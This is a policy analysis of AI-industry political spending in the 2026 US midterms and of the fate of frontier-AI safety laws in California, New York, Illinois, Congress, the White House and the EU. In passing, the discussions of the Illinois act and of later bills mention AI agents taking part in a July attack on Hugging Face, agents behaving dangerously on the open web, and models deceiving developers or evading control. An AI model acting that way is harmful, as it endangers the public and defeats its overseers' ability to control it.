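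Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to industry-affiliated political groups before the midterms. It treats both camps' donations as a single effort by a small group to buy influence over its own regulation. That is a fair complaint about democracy, but it doesn't help a legislator choose between two groups of donors who want opposite laws.

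A better test of motive is whether a company or its staff make sacrifices that their rivals avoid. Anthropic's delay passes this test, although the sacrifice seems to have been small. Personal donations are also evidence of motive. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), one of the larger individual donors to a committee that supports stricter rules works at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. A Meta employee has no obvious financial reason to help Anthropic. Gage reports that staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI funded another pro-safety group, Dream NYC, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded the other side.

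Both motives are probably at work, often in the same person. Someone who believes her company is the most careful one will sincerely think that a law that helps it is good for the world. Officials would therefore do better to look at what a proposed rule requires, and of whom, than to guess why a company supports it.

### The money in the midterms

Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single federal law that would override state laws. A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to support stronger safeguards. Each had one committee to support Republicans and another to support Democrats, so that it could have allies in whichever party won.

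The super PACs in the Leading the Future network have raised $80.8 million, according to the network's page on Citation Needed's spending tracker. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans, a married couple, gave $75 million of that. NOTUS (2026) reported that the group had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but this included affiliated nonprofits, which don't have to reveal their donors. The Leading the Future PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

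On the other side, the nonprofit Public First Action said by the end of June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given it $20 million by then, and Gage puts the company's total by November at $40 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. That condition may have mattered less than it seems to, because a donation that pays for a group's other work frees the rest of its budget for campaigns. Public First Action supplied about three-quarters of the money that the network's Democratic committee had raised by September.

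*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage, who uses a different tracker, puts the total at $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from groups that wanted stricter rules and $27.9 million from the industry's side. When Leading the Future launched, few people would have predicted that the groups that wanted stricter rules would spend more.

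The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, whose winner was almost certain to take the seat. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, nearly all the money it spent opposing candidates. An early advertisement said that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, who came second.

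The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat went from one supporter of AI rules to another, though Leading the Future could still call the result a victory. The side that spent nearly twice as much lost. Future legislators might still avoid sponsoring AI bills because doing so had brought $8 million of hostile advertising.

After the primaries, the industry became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A campaign finance researcher told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. Altman said that month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

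The table shows some of the main contests, with figures from Stan and Citation Needed and results from Gage.

| Race | Leading the Future | Groups wanting stricter rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | $8.2M against Alex Bores | About $15M for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | About $5M for Darline Graham (Republican) | — | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st district | For Aaron Flint (Republican) | Against Flint | Flint lost |
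| North Carolina 1st district | For Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th district | For Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | For Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th district | — | For Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska Senate | — | For Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

### Why win rates mislead

A group can win nearly all its races by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that on one primary day in March, all three Republican candidates backed by Leading the Future won. All three were running for safe Republican seats. The group then announced support for three more candidates in Republican seats, two of whom Trump had already endorsed, according to Fox News.

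The practice comes from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, was the model for Leading the Future. A Fairshake spokesman said after the midterms that its candidates had won about 92% of their races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favoured and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent $154.5 million, about half of it to support candidates who lost.

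Leading the Future's record in competitive races depends on which races count as competitive. Gage says the network entered three such races in the general election and lost them all. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only one, the Senate race in South Carolina. Neither counts Florida's 25th district, although Gage mentions Moskowitz's win there separately from the network's wins in safe seats.

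Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, two groups that set out to punish candidates friendly to the AI industry, chose 11 targets between them, and all 11 lost. That record can mislead. Both groups targeted the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so there were only ten candidates, and nine of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. If each of the nine had an 80% chance of losing without any AI money, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time. With a 90% chance each, it would happen 39% of the time. The true odds were higher, because a national swing moves many races together. Gage also warns that the effects of the money and the swing are hard to separate. The tenth candidate, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so the swing can't explain his defeat.

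Public First's results come closest to a natural comparison, because one network supported candidates of both parties on the same issue in the same year. Of the general-election candidates Gage lists, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. If support for AI safety had been decisive, more of the Republicans should have won. Pete Ricketts, the one who did, also benefited from almost $13.5 million that Fairshake spent against his opponent, so Public First deserves little of the credit for his win.

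Many of the advertisements never mentioned AI, which is another reason not to read a win as a vote on it. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat. One promoted a Democrat in Utah as a man who had fought Trump's movement, and another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". A voter persuaded by either would not have known that AI investors had paid for it, or what those investors wanted from Congress.

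To measure the effect of the money, a researcher would need races that differed only in spending. A group could help by choosing at random which of 40 similar districts received its advertisements, and then comparing the results. No campaign is likely to agree to this, because it would have to withhold advertisements from some close races.

### Whether voters were voting on AI

An NBC exit poll cited by Gage found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests. Both can be true, because a person who is asked about an issue can easily call it a major factor even if she would have voted for the same party without it. AI also ranked well below the cost of living in Navigator's polls.

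Ballot measures are clearer evidence because people voted on the subject itself. Voters in ten states rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local measures. In South Carolina, the winning Senate candidate, Annie Andrews, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Trump had said in the summer that communities that rejected data centres would end up "backwards and poor", according to TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*.

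This partly supports Koonin's claim that Americans object more to AI's local effects than to more capable models. The votes might still slow the development of those models. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs has warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States. But refusing data centres is a very blunt way to prevent loss of control, because a county that refuses one doesn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, and the developer may build somewhere else.

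### What politicians took from the results

Politicians' beliefs about the election may affect new laws more than the actual causes of the results. Fairshake and Leading the Future could be effective without winning every race, as long as legislators feared becoming the next target. Their record of wins and losses doesn't include bills that legislators were too afraid to introduce. White and Hashim both think that fear has now weakened, and Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law on frontier models in early 2027, though he concedes that Trump would still have to sign it.

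Politicians in both parties drew similar lessons. The Democratic representative Lori Trahan argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed guardrails for AI and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Sean Spicer, Trump's press secretary in his first term, told Republicans in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (2026) that they had lost ground on AI safety and should write the president's voluntary accord with AI companies into law to win the issue by 2028. Both have an interest in finding a mandate in the results, and the evidence for one is thin, but legislators who believe in the mandate will act on it.

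In the first three months of 2026, 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations also spent $20 million on federal lobbying, according to Issue One's *New report details how Big Tech injects huge sums* (2026). Lobbyists can change the definition of a "frontier model" or the date on which a duty starts, and few voters would hear of it. This influence threatens an early rule after its sponsors have won the public argument, when the remaining disputes are about wording. Leading the Future ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent and said it was preparing for 2028.

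## The record of AI bills and voluntary agreements

California's legislature has passed two bills on severe risks from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter one, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 exactly a year later. Both bills were meant to become law before AI could help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

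The table compares the final texts of the two bills.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Much the same |
| Preventing harm | Take reasonable care that the model doesn't cause or enable critical harm | Dropped |
| Release | No release if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down fully before training starts | Dropped |
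| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have let a court decide that a company's safeguards were too weak, whereas a company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak plan and following it. In Casper and colleagues' terms, California dropped the substantive rules and kept most of the process rules. It also reduced the fines. If a model's computing power cost $1 billion, the developer could have been fined $100 million under SB 1047 for a first violation that caused harm, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

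In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom agreed with the bill's sponsor that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill picked out models by their size and cost, so a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous and escape the rules. But SB 53, which he later signed, also picks out models by the computing power used to train them, and it reserves its heavier duties for companies with large revenues. Because SB 53 kept the feature he criticised and dropped the strict duties, their strictness probably mattered more to his veto than the message suggested.

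After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They recommended more disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and third-party assessments. SB 53 included all of these except third-party assessments. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added a requirement to hire auditors from 2030 but removed it before the final vote.

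SB 1047 reached the agenda but was not enacted. SB 53 passed, took effect in January 2026 and has survived its first year. Its enforcement is harder to judge because only the attorney general can sue and the incident reports are confidential. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its published plan required. OpenAI disputed this. The accusation still shows one use of a disclosure law, because nobody outside the company could have made it without a published plan.

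### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own strict bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version barred companies from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text into line with SB 53.

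New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days. It also set a higher threshold for what counts as a catastrophe, 100 deaths or serious injuries instead of 50, according to a comparison in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2026).

In both states, a majority of legislators voted for a strict rule before any AI disaster, and the governor blocked or weakened it. This is some evidence against the argument that heads of government have the strongest personal reason to act early. A governor may have felt that one state couldn't do much about a worldwide danger, or may have worried more about AI companies leaving.

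### Illinois and the independent audit

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which had passed the legislature with broad support (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). The act closely follows the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

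The act covers three dangers: expert-level help with making weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading the control of its developer or user. To count as catastrophic, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. AI can already carry out cyberattacks, but the act comes before any on that scale and before any model can permanently escape human control.

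An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out how the audits would work. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

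The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act, which mostly means whether it has followed its own safety framework. Suppose a developer's framework promises to stop using a model internally if tests show that it can get around oversight, and tests show that a new model can. If the developer keeps using the model anyway, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. If the developer instead rewrites the framework to allow the model, it only has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The act therefore turns a company's voluntary commitments into rules that apply under certain conditions, but the company still chooses those conditions and can change them.

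The audit still has some use. A company that weakens its own safeguards has to do so in public, and an auditor can catch one that claims to run tests it doesn't run. But the maximum fine, $3 million for a repeat violation, is a weak deterrent. It is 0.03% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

Unlike the imaginary Model Containment Act, which had no funding, the Illinois act lets the state's emergency management agency charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the scheme. Enforcement therefore depends less on the next state budget.

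The attack on Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of the year, became public ten days after Pritzker signed the Illinois act. Although the act was written with such incidents in mind, it isn't clear that it would have required OpenAI to report its agents' part in the attack. Loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which a company's lawyers could dispute.

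Enforcement can't be judged yet. Levi and colleagues report that the act takes effect in January 2027 and that the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

### Attempts to override the states

State laws can also fail to survive opposition from Congress or the president. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, tried to agree on a five-year version with exceptions. After that deal collapsed, the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the ban from the bill.

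The Senate's vote to remove the ban on state AI regulation makes support for such regulation look stronger than it was. Cruz, the ban's main advocate there, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. The vote shows that senators would no longer defend the ban in that form, but not how many would accept a narrower one. House leaders considered adding an override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill that December, but gave that up too.

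President Trump then tried to block state AI laws by executive order. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that were "more than minimally burdensome" and the Commerce Department to list them, according to The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). An order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on lawsuits and on deterring legislators, and so far it has deterred few. Six months later, states were regulating AI more and had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Pritzker signed the Illinois act despite the administration's strong opposition and said that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate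 risks* (2026).

The White House also published a legislative framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), its entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed but not enacted.

Colorado's own legislators postponed and then repealed the state's law on AI bias. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that in July 2026, after the repeal, federal officials were still citing the law as an example of what they opposed. Unlike the frontier laws, it applied to ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions about people, such as employers and lenders, and every state has many of those. SB 53's heavier duties fall on a handful of very large companies, some of which say they support it.

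### The FRONTIER Act

By mid-2026, catastrophic risk was one of the few areas of AI legislation making progress in Washington, according to *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would impose federal duties on frontier developers in return for overriding state laws for three years.

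People on both sides disliked the bipartisan draft bill to preempt state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding the states a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

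The draft's audits were stricter than Illinois's. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors, who would visit twice a year and whenever the center's director asked. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that they would also assess whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. A company could therefore fail the audit for having a weak plan, even if it followed the plan perfectly.

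On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill places greater duties on larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports Obernolte's statement that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States in the lead. The bill tracker PolicyRisk describes the audits as annual, so the sponsors seem to have halved their frequency since June.

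*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, goes further than the state laws in one respect. It defines a critical safety incident to include any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt, so it would have a better chance of covering an incident like the July attack.

The bill would also let a cabinet secretary issue an emergency order restricting a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, adds that this would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on such grounds. That protects companies from improvised bans, but it could also keep the government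 from acting in time if the procedure proved too slow.

In return, states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says this would prevent a patchwork of state rules. If this restriction had been law in 2025, New York and Illinois might never have gone beyond California's requirements.

The FRONTIER Act reached the agenda but got no further. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer and that none had reached the floor by 17 September. Any bill that hasn't passed expires when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The sponsors will then have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act, and they can revise it for a Congress that Trahan's party controls.

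### Stricter bills after the July attack

A bipartisan bill would go further than audits by allowing the Department of Homeland Security to order the shutdown of AI systems it judged capable of "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

In September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate AI immediately. They described the Hugging Face attack and said that Anthropic and Meta had since acknowledged dangerous behaviour by their own agents on the open web. They wanted expert federal oversight of safety testing and a government-led response to incidents, with public findings. They also wanted the states to keep their power to oversee the industry (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026). Kwame Raoul,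 who issued that statement, would enforce the Illinois act.

The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would pause AI and ban superintelligence, is the strictest of all. Polls found majority support for it, but it hasn't become law, and its sponsors had little chance of passing it while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill would take effect before superintelligence exists, whereas the kill switch was prompted by a disaster and is early only for worse ones.

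### Voluntary agreements with the White House

The Trump administration has preferred to ask companies for promises. In May 2026 it drafted an order giving the government 90 days to examine new frontier models, and several companies planned to send executives to the signing. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump called off the signing because he didn't like the text and feared for the American lead over China. In June he signed a revised order for a voluntary arrangement with a 30-day examination period. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* attributes the delay to pressure from industry, including from Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks.

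Even so, the order was a change of direction. Seventeen months earlier, Trump had revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. The new order brought back a weaker version of that idea.

On 29 September, Trump signed a wider accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The vice president praised the accord as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

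The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that reviews by the companies' boards are also scheduled for January. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

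Voluntary auditors should thus be in place a full year before Illinois can require any, which is an advantage if capabilities are growing quickly. But the companies will be choosing auditors before they have agreed on standards for the controls those auditors are meant to check. The accord also isn't a law, so it can't count as enacted regulation, and a court would have nothing to enforce if a company dropped out.

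### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union adopted stricter duties than any American state, and did so before an AI disaster. The Commission's 2021 proposal barely covered general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added rules for them. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead, but negotiators kept the duties binding after three days of talks in December 2023.

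Companies have to document their general-purpose models and summarise the data used to train them. The act classes the most capable models as carrying "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A company can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. A company with revenue of $10 billion could therefore be fined $300 million, a hundred times the largest fine in Illinois. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

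The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale into compliance. A code of practice explains how to comply. Under the code, a developer should send a first report within five days of learning about a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, even if no one was injured. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

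The European Commission has dropped or proposed delaying other parts of Europe's plans to regulate AI. In 2025 it abandoned a separate proposal on liability for AI. That November it proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not propose changing the starting date for the duties on powerful general-purpose models.

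Leicht had expected this combination to cause trouble. Safety campaigners mainly wanted the rules on general-purpose models, but to rescue the act at the last minute they had to defend all of it, including parts that many politicians hated. So far, most of the retreat has been from the unpopular parts, and the safety rules have fared better than he feared.

Strict rules may have been easier to adopt in Europe because most of the companies they restrict are American. France and Germany objected partly to protect their own young AI firms, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which were small compared with OpenAI or Google.

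### Outcomes by strictness

| Kind of duty | Measures | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | California, New York, Illinois and EU laws | Enacted in all four |
| Incident reporting | The same four laws | Enacted in all four |
| Independent audits | Illinois act | Enacted, starts in 2028 |
| Independent audits | FRONTIER Act | Not passed |
| Independent audits | White House accord | Voluntary |
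| Power to stop a dangerous model | EU AI Act | Enacted |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | FRONTIER Act, Homeland Security bill | Not passed |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | SB 1047 | Vetoed |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | First version of the RAISE Act | Removed by amendment |
| Government review before release | June 2026 order | Voluntary |
| Pause | Sanders and Casar bill | Not passed |

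In the United States, the pattern is clear for enactment. Legislators have passed mild rules without waiting for harm, and no strict rule has become law. Illinois's audits are the most demanding duty to get through, and they did so shortly before the Hugging Face attack, so even a moderately strict rule didn't need an incident of that kind. (It did have the news of Anthropic's hacking model that spring.)

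It is less clear that strict rules have failed for lack of a harmful incident. The July attack helped put a kill switch on the agenda, but Congress didn't pass it. Two state legislatures had approved bans on unreasonably risky releases in 2024 and 2025 without an incident to cite. But no executive has been willing to sign strict rules. A worse incident might change that, though the July attack evidently didn't.

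There is some evidence that mild rules lead to stricter ones. California required disclosure, New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added audits while copying most of the rest. Illinois also lets a developer comply by following a federal law, if that law requires equivalent audits and incident reports. Each legislature could argue that it was adding one duty to a law that companies already had to obey elsewhere. But no state has yet tightened its own law, and AI's growing capabilities over the same period could also explain the sequence.

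Mild rules have also replaced stricter ones. New York's legislature had passed a ban on risky releases, but amendments weakened the RAISE Act to the level of California's SB 53. SB 53 let companies ask for the same rules everywhere and gave a governor who wanted a milder bill a text to copy. It thus led to weaker rules in New York, though it raised the minimum in Illinois. Federal law could make the limit on state rules permanent, because the FRONTIER Act would stop any state from adding further duties. The Act's own duties would therefore matter most to someone chiefly concerned about loss of control, since states could no longer make up for weak ones.

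### Forecasts for the 2027 Congress

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Hashim, writing the morning after the election, suspected Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act within a few months. He expected tough safety standards, mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and a narrower override of state laws. He thought strict liability for developers was also possible. Approval before release would be a big jump, since no American legislature has enacted anything like it for AI.

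By Hashim's provisional count, Democrats would have up to 56 senators and 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, assuming no Democrat defects. Getting four Republican senators looks achievable for a popular bill, but getting eleven is much harder, so a strict law probably needs Trump's signature.

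Hashim thinks Trump might sign, because he hates losing, may replace the advisers who led him to defeat, and will hear fewer objections from AI companies. Trump's record in 2026 suggests he would prefer a milder law. He cut the review of new models to 30 days and kept it voluntary, and he chose an accord without penalties. Making the accord's audits compulsory would be a smaller step for him than requiring government approval, and the six companies would find it hard to argue that such a law was unworkable.

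The override of state laws may be the hardest part to settle. The White House has sought it more persistently than anything else, and Democrats could agree to a partial override in exchange for stricter federal duties. But a broader override could lose more votes among Democrats who want to protect their states' laws and Republicans who agree with Chip Roy.
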